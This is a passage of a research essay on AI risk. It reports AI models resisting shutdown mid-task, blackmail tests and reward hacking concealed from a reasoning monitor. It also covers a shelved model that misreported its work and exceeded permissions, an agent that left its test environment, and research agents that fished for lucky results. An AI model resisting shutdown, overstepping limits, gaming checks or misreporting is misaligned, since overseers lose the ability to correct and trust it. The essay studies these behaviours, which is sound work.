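Training Claude on examples of good behaviour had little effect alone, but worked much better when the examples included the reasons for that behaviour. The most efficient training was the least like the test, because it used conversations in which the user has to make the decision and the model only gives advice. This suggests that Claude learned something more general than how to pass the test.

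Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). Haiku 4.5's score means little because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had similar training and a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's zero is more impressive because Anthropic had not trained it on such scenarios. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. A model that misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs would pass a 100-run test about nine times out of ten.

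The Next Web points out that blackmail harms its victim just as much if the model is only imitating a character. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. If models picked up the behaviour from stories, other stories can weaken it, as Anthropic found, but if it comes from having a goal at all, it may return whenever a model has something important to finish.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

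Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of resistance to shutdown. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

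Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interrupted its work, it still resisted 67% of the time. The rate dropped to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad doesn't find the original rates surprising. The models had been told to finish a task, and had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt it. A team at Google DeepMind tested this explanation on three leading models in a similar set-up. When the team told the models that shutdown took priority over the task and explained how to comply, resistance disappeared. It did not return when the team added that the models would be wiped and replaced by something better. In another version, the shutdown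 request came only after the models had finished their maths task, and they complied every time.

That last version is the most useful control in this research. A model with a drive to survive would have as much reason to resist after finishing the maths as while doing it. These models almost certainly weren't trying to survive, at least not strongly enough to affect what they did.

But the coffee robot also resists because it has coffee to fetch, not because it is trying to survive. Russell's argument therefore predicts what the DeepMind team found, which was resistance during a task and none afterwards. The control counts heavily against the idea that machines would resist in order to survive, but it fits Russell's account quite well. The results in which a clearly worded request was enough to override the task should trouble Russell's side, because the wording would not have affected a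 machine with a truly fixed objective.

Thorstad uses his dog to show how a preference for carrying on can coexist with obedience. The dog picked up something disgusting on a walk and wanted to eat it, but dropped it when he asked. Today's models may likewise prefer to carry on with their work but stop when clearly told to. A pessimist would reply that the dog knew its owner was watching, and that models might not obey when unobserved.

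He gives several reasons why the shutdown study shouldn't worry people much about catastrophe. It covered one task in which the models could do no serious harm, and most of the trouble came from one model, Grok 4. The point about harm is strong. A model that also gives weight to human welfare would have a reason to accept shutdown if its actions threatened a disaster, and nobody tested that. But he understates how much the other models resisted, since GPT-5 and o3 also did so most of the time until the researchers told them not to. Someone who needs to stop a system in an emergency may not have written the right instruction in advance.

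### Tests that look like ordinary work

Because models often recognise contrived tests, researchers have started to hide opportunities to misbehave in normal tasks. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes how Google DeepMind did this with what it calls honeypots. The models worked on coding tasks in the company's real software for alignment research, where they had a chance to tamper with safeguards such as the monitor that reads a model's reasoning. A model that was only trying to complete its task would have no reason to tamper with them.

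In October 2026, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced model, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The absence of sabotage is one of the more encouraging results so far, because a system trying to avoid later correction would sabotage its monitoring.

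How encouraging this is depends on whether Argon knew it was being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that the evidence on how this affects its behaviour is mixed. He quotes Argon deciding against a trick because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That was the right decision, but the same reason would not stop a system that expected nobody to find out.

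Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. A reader commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* mentions that some models behaved less safely because they treated the test as a challenge to deceive well. The reader also says that sabotage became rarer when phrases like "a powerful agentic AI" were removed from the prompt. This supports the view that dramatic wording produces some of the bad behaviour, so the rate of bad behaviour in any one test is a poor guide to how the model behaves in actual use.

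Google also couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the level of ability at which a model might undermine or evade human oversight. This is compatible with the honeypot results, which concern Argon's behavior rather than its abilities. But as models get better at avoiding detection, finding no sabotage becomes weaker evidence that none took place.

Other evaluators have found no simple trend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6, and was much more likely to misrepresent its reasoning in its output. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. AISI cautions that it tested only a limited number of scenarios.

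IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that Argon agents repeatedly overstepped their limits after the research company Trajectory Labs gave them an impossible task and told them never to stop, although the company admits that its procedures were flawed. An order never to stop comes close to giving the machine a fixed objective, so this is roughly the behaviour Russell would expect. It also shows that a user's careless instruction can bring back a problem that a researcher can remove with careful wording.

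### Reasoning that no longer tells people much

Many of these tests rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If that reasoning is honest, people can spot a bad plan in time to stop it. An accident at Google showed how training can spoil this reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng's *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the accident affected a small experimental run and not Argon itself.

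In one training run, a model engaged in reward hacking, getting high scores through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. A penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The model did not disclose about 11.2% of its hacks at the start of training and about 36.4% by the end.

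Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the rise of 26% applies to their number:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Admitted shortcuts fell by a tenth, but total shortcuts rose by a quarter and hidden ones quadrupled, so counting only the admitted ones would make the problem appear to have shrunk. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. It is therefore fairly clear that the penalty caused more shortcuts to go unmentioned.

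The same objection doesn't fully apply to Anthropic's progress on blackmail, because Kutasov and colleagues measured what the models did as well as what they wrote. But the accident is a serious warning for anyone who plans to train away talk of avoiding shutdown. For this reason, Google avoids training its models against its monitors and has urged other companies to keep their models' reasoning readable.

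Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it then does worse on hard tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, because any plan to take control from people would presumably be a hard task. A system that hid its reasoning might therefore plan badly, though nobody knows how long that will remain true.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

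OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain also said it did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

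None of this involved resisting shutdown, and a drive to survive isn't needed to explain it. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Astra had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permissions. This looks like the same conflict as in the shutdown tests. Companies also have a reason to favour persistence, because customers pay for finished work.

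The false accounts may be the more serious fault, because people can correct only what they know about. Wiener's point about the off switch applies to an owner whose machine reports that everything went well.

OpenAI found the problem before release and cancelled the launch, so an optimist can fairly say that the system worked. However, the more capable model behaved worse, which supports a more pessimistic view. OpenAI plans to find the cause and then reward the correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Google's accident gives reason to ask whether such training produces honest reports or only reports that look honest to the grader. OpenAI has written that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

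People can also fail to stop a system that isn't resisting if the shutdown mechanism doesn't work. Ynet, an Israeli news site, describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent went outside the limits of its test environment. Monitoring detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent ran for more than two hours.

### What would change people's minds

Sceptics like Thorstad accept that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too. They don't accept that this shows models would resist when the result would be a catastrophe. They should be most persuaded by a repeat of the DeepMind control with the opposite outcome, in which several companies' models resisted a clear request to shut down after finishing their work, in a setting the models took to be real. Unfinished work and unclear instructions could not explain that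 resistance. If it also survived training like Anthropic's and became more common in more capable models, it would be hard to keep attributing it to the scenario.

More clean results on tests like the existing ones will do little to persuade a pessimist, who expects a clever system to pass them. It would help to know how often the tests catch a system that has a hidden aim. Researchers can find out by deliberately training hidden aims into some models and asking independent auditors to identify them. Suppose the auditors catch nine out of ten models with a hidden aim and never flag a model without one. If they then find nothing wrong with a new model, someone who thought it 50% likely to have a hidden aim should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they had caught only two out of ten, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

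A pessimist could still object that an aim researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and that a much more capable system would hide its aims better. To answer this, engineers would probably have to explain from a model's inner workings why it accepts correction, and correctly predict how it will behave in situations that are new to it. They can't yet do this for any leading model.

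Even very good tests of present systems might not settle the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's podcast interview with one by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The two men largely agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Someone who expects slow progress and small, reversible failures can accept a model that resists shutdown once in 1,000 times, expecting engineers to notice and fix the problem. Yampolskiy thinks one failure in a powerful enough system could leave people no chance to recover.

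## Whether there would be time to correct mistakes

LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement is a common one. Koçak and colleagues collected 209 conclusions about existential risk from podcast interviews and found that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Forecasts of how fast AI will change are among the most important. If a hospital's AI system gives bad advice and its replacement is two years away, doctors have time to notice, complain and get it fixed. If a much more capable system arrives every few weeks, they will still be investigating a version that nobody uses any more.

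### Why change could be slow

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They think AI's effects depend on people adopting it, which takes decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI like a separate species that will transform or destroy the world by itself.

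They distinguish steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals then start using the product, and eventually organisations change how they work. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later steps. A model that can pass a bar exam is of little use to a law firm until someone connects it to the firm's files, an insurer agrees to cover its mistakes, and the partners decide what to charge for a week's work that now takes an hour.

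Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners could buy electric power from the 1880s, but it did little for productivity until the 1920s. At first owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory, which often required a new building.

Adoption can be even slower where mistakes can kill people, and Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of why it should be. Epic, which makes medical records software, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Outside researchers found the problem, and Epic changed the tool.

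Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to learn from mistakes, so they prefer resilience to policies aimed at preventing one imagined catastrophe. Resilience is the ability to limit many kinds of harm and recover from them. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but a filter in the recipient's mail program can stop a fraudulent email whoever wrote it. They also think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports their argument that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

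Resilience is a good choice when we don't know which disaster to expect. A city with a second water supply is better off after a flood, a cyberattack or an AI failure. But resilience only helps if people can still recover, and an AI system that had taken control could take over the second water supply too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also points out that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor, although the essay accepts that they are probably closer to right about the job market in 2035.

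Narayanan and Kapoor have since acknowledged that they could be wrong. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a research organisation whose aims include collecting evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities do, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

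### How AI research could feed on itself

AI companies are an exception to slow adoption. They use their own systems eagerly, and a model can help build the next one without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. If AI becomes good at AI research, each system could help produce a better one, much as Good argued in 1965. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of this view expect that once AI does most of the research, the number of human experts will no longer limit progress. AI might also relieve a shortage of computing power by speeding up the design and production of chips.

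Whether this would lead to an explosion depends on how much further progress each improvement causes. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In simplified terms, a 10% improvement made by people would lead to a further 1% or 2% from AI, then to much smaller gains, and the total would level off at between 11% and 12.5%. If each 10% led to another 10%, progress would never level off. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

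One reason for weak feedback is that AI doesn't speed up all parts of research equally. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if the other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at some of their work and no faster at the rest:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed |
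|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times as fast |
| Nine tenths | 5.7 times as fast |
| All of it | 12 times as fast |

If AI speeds up only half the work, even infinitely fast AI can at most double the overall speed. But automating the last tenth of the work more than doubles the overall speed again, so modest gains while people still do part of the work are weak evidence about what happens once AI does all of it.

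The need for computing power and experiments could slow the remaining work. A test that needs a thousand chips for a week takes a week whether a person or an AI thought of it, so a company with ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips would mostly have more tests waiting to run. Better judgement about which tests to run would reduce this problem, so whether AI has that judgement may matter more than how fast it can write code.

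Over the course of 2026, forecasts of when AI will do AI research have mostly moved earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz collects several in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in November. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 about six weeks before the article and later 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9 for Anthropic's benchmark scores. The writer Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's internal data to project that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year, assuming that a short and very recent trend continues. OpenAI's target is a little later and has barely moved. In February, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* described OpenAI's plan for a fully automated research workforce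 in about two years. In November, the company was still aiming to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's figure comes from the closest look outsiders have had at this feedback. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They are confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up, and they guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

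METR's estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees reported being up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

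Progress can also speed up without any feedback, because a new method can double the pace once without making it keep increasing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of AI ability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

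A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose two years' worth of progress at the old pace has just doubled the speed of research. The table shows how many months each of the next four equal batches of progress would take if the speed changes only when a batch is complete.

| What each further batch does to the speed | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
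| Adds the same amount again | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 30.8 |
| Doubles it again | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |

At the top row's pace, a law that took two years to write would come into force after four years' worth of progress. At the bottom row's pace, it would be more than eight. The bottom row's pace can't continue for long, because experiments take time, but METR's result is consistent with all three rows. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the study and aren't confident.

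METR's work also gives an example of how long it can take to notice a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had by then finished training at least two more models. Nothing terrible happened in those months, but the threshold was supposed to give advance notice, and the public did not learn that it might have been crossed until the company had moved on to newer models.

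### Whether AI can do the research alone

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers instead of replacing them. When other researchers have left AI to do a whole project on its own, the results have been much less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI describe giving two models 3,000 hours each on a graphics chip and asking them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent method, invented by people and unseen by either model, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

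OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that didn't come from a real improvement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. If scores typically vary by one point through chance, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People therefore have to check everything such a system reports, which uses up much of the time it saves. Two newer models failed to match the human method even though they had probably seen it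 in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

A Princeton-led team found similar weaknesses when it gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and a budget of $3,000 each, and the original authors reviewed their work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents were good at reading the literature and running hundreds of experiments. But according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else. They also left more than half of their money unspent. The scores could be somewhat harsh, because the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred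 their own approach to the question.

These results are consistent with METR's. A researcher who knows which experiment to run can get a lot of help from a system that runs it quickly and well, even if the system would have chosen a poor one. For now, human judgement seems to be the main thing keeping the loop from closing, which gives people some control over its speed. It is hard to say how long this will last, because two papers and one training method are a small sample, the companies have stronger unreleased models, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

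### How quickly people are adopting AI

Figures from 2024 fit the slow case well. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, as Narayanan showed in slides based on the essay. Reorganising a job around a chatbot can take years, even though trying one takes a minute.

More recent figures suggest that adoption is speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has been growing in 2026 at a pace equivalent to 8-fold a year. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so total growth would speed up even if each company kept growing at the same rate.

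If the use of AI at work grew as fast as this revenue, it could go from 1% of working hours to 64% in two years. If it doubled each year, that would take six years. The true rate is probably closer to the slower one, because revenue can rise quickly when a few eager customers, such as software companies, spend much more. American unemployment was still 4% in November 2026, which also suggests that most employers have not yet reorganised around AI. In an interview with Persuasion in July, Narayanan still expected the big effects to take "decades, not months or years".

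Slow adoption gives people more time to deal with lost jobs and faulty medical software. It would also delay most of the cures that Amodei hopes for. But it gives much less protection against misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a bank doesn't need a new factory or a regulator's approval. It also gives little protection against loss of control inside an AI company, where a dangerous system could exist before the rest of the economy had adopted anything like it. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how long the economy will take to change, people could still run out of time to correct the most serious mistakes.

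### What Russell got wrong in 2022

Russell had spent years warning about the risks of success in AI, but in his 2022 essay he called it "overly optimistic" to suggest that more data and computing power would be enough to achieve it. The language systems of the time had processed thousands of times more text than any person could read, yet he found their understanding brittle and "often parrot-like". He thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs in several areas, including planning over long periods.

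He also thought that within a decade researchers would probably stop relying mainly on deep learning, in which large neural networks learn a task from examples. He expected them to use neural networks for raw data such as images, and otherwise return to systems that represent knowledge explicitly and reason with logic and probability. Engineers can inspect such systems more easily and improve them by adding facts. He gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example, and admitted that many of his colleagues disagreed.

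OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and companies then spent enormous sums on more data and computing power. The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks. Russell's decade lasts until 2032, so he could still be right about the change of method, but so far the field has moved in the opposite direction. Logic has become important mainly for checking the work of neural networks, as when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

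Russell was partly right, because scale wasn't the only thing that mattered. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models look like the sort of new idea he said the field needed, although they came from within deep learning. His forecast was still partly wrong, but he had also written that breakthroughs are "inherently unpredictable".

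People who expect slow progress should be more careful about concluding that an ability AI lacks must be far away. Research judgement may look as hard to automate now as language understanding did in 2022. Russell's mistake weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less, because their argument depends mainly on how people adopt AI. It even partly supports them, since AI became capable much faster than Russell expected without causing mass unemployment.

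People who expect an intelligence explosion can fairly point out that an expert who took success in AI very seriously still underestimated how soon it might come. But his mistake doesn't show that every supposed obstacle will disappear. The progress since 2022 took a huge increase in spending and a new kind of model, and neither is certain to happen again. Forecasters have also expected success too soon, as Simon did with chess.

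Russell's case for preparing early did not depend on this forecast. Judging by the years since 2022, people may have less time than he thought.

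## How opinion has shifted

Like Russell, other AI researchers have brought their forecasts forward, and they now expect success much sooner than they did in 2016. Some of the most famous also talk openly about dangers that a panel of leading researchers played down in 2009. Researchers' public statements have changed much more than the estimates they give in surveys.

### From reassurance to a research plan

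The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008, chaired by Horvitz and Selman. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Panel members suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and directing their attention to more immediate problems.

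The panel met at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed in 1975 to restrict their experiments with DNA. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, thought the two situations were very different. The biologists faced a sudden new power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with their own progress. The chairs gave hardly any reason to expect success in AI to go well other than this slow progress, which was a good reason only to expect success late. The panel did want more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion.

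A panel's one- or two-sentence summary of its members' views can hide a worried minority. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 computer scientists in and around the field. Asked about the risk that machines might eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). So the later shift was probably in part a change in what researchers were willing to say in public.

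In 2013 Russell raised the question on a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the field's main international meeting. In his slides, titled *The Future of AI*, he argued that an industrial and military race was already under way and that success "would be the biggest event in human history". On the next slide he added that it might also be the last. The panellists included Henry Kautz, a recent president of the AAAI, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. In 2009 the AAAI's panel had treated such ideas mainly as a preoccupation of novelists and futurists.

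Russell used the same line in his 2014 newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, adding that people might still learn to avoid the risks. The 2015 research plan was milder. In it, Russell and colleagues cited the AAAI panel as a forerunner and wrote that few people would argue "with great confidence" that AI had only a negligible chance of success. They did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was. Someone who agreed with the 2009 panel could therefore have signed the open letter in good conscience, so we can't infer from its nearly 7,000 signatures how many researchers were worried.

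### What researchers say in surveys

Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Respondents had to assume that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then assign probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe.

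The best-known surveys since then come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 replies and gave different versions of the same question to random parts of the sample. The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, 2,052 people replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses.

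| Asked in | People invited | Response rate | Outcome in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 549 people in four groups | 31% | Existential catastrophe, assuming success | – | 18% |
| 2012–13 | The 100 most-cited authors only | 29% | The same | – | 8% |
| 2023 | About 20,000 authors | 15% | "Extremely bad", such as extinction, assuming success | 5% | 9% |
| 2023 | The same | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
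| 2023 | The same | 15% | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | The same | 15% | The same from AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024 | 19,874 authors | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 10% | 18.3% |

On the question that assumes success, the average seems to have halved in ten years, from 18% to 9%, but much of the drop comes from a change in who answered. In the earlier survey, 72 of the 170 replies came from people from the conferences on general intelligence, who gave the worst outcome 24% on average. The most-cited authors gave it 8% and the Greek researchers 6%, close to the 9% that a much larger group of working researchers gave in 2023. These figures are rough, because those two groups had only 55 respondents and the AI Impacts average was 14% in 2022. Still, they don't suggest that researchers became much more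 worried during a decade that ended with the release of ChatGPT.

The 5% and 10% figures from 2023 differ because the questions were worded differently. One asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction, and the other asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause it. The second event is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet researchers gave it 10% and the first 5%. Naming a cause perhaps makes the outcome easier to imagine. No individual was inconsistent, because each person saw only one version.

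The question was the same in 2023 and 2024, so the rise in the median answer from 5% to 10% is probably real, but it looks bigger than it is. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when very few people change their minds. If 51 of 101 researchers say 5% and 50 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if one of the 51 switches. The averages are a better guide here. Across all three versions of the extinction question, the average rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%, only slightly more than chance might produce.

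Researchers changed their minds much more about timing. In 2016 they gave even odds that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date moved to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in 2024. The dates themselves are unreliable, because people who were asked in 2024 when machines could take over every *occupation*, instead of every task, said 2098. But that date was also earlier than in 2022, when it was 2164, so the shift is almost certainly real.

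Low response rates raise another doubt, because worried people may be more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported complaints about the survey's links to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a threat to human existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers that the invitations didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

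This makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced the result, but people who had thought about the subject and dismissed it may still have chosen not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace guesses that such objectors could make up at most about a tenth of non-respondents.

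Other surveys give very different results, mostly because they asked different people or different questions:

- At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to almost the same extinction question was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an evening about existential risk are not typical, even of Harvard.
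- When a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers left them free to name their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, as Portfolio reports. Someone can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.
- In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

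Grace and colleagues mention an even larger effect in a study of college graduates. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events put the risk from AI nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them may be smaller. Still, the difference between 5% and 10% is too unreliable to support strong conclusions. The surveys give fairly good support to the weaker claim that about half of the researchers who reply consider a catastrophe from AI more than a remote possibility.

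### Statements on extinction and superintelligence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The statement didn't specify how large the risk was or what anyone should do about it, which is probably why so many people who disagreed about both could sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some signatories' estimates of the risk. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei has given a range of 10% to 25%.

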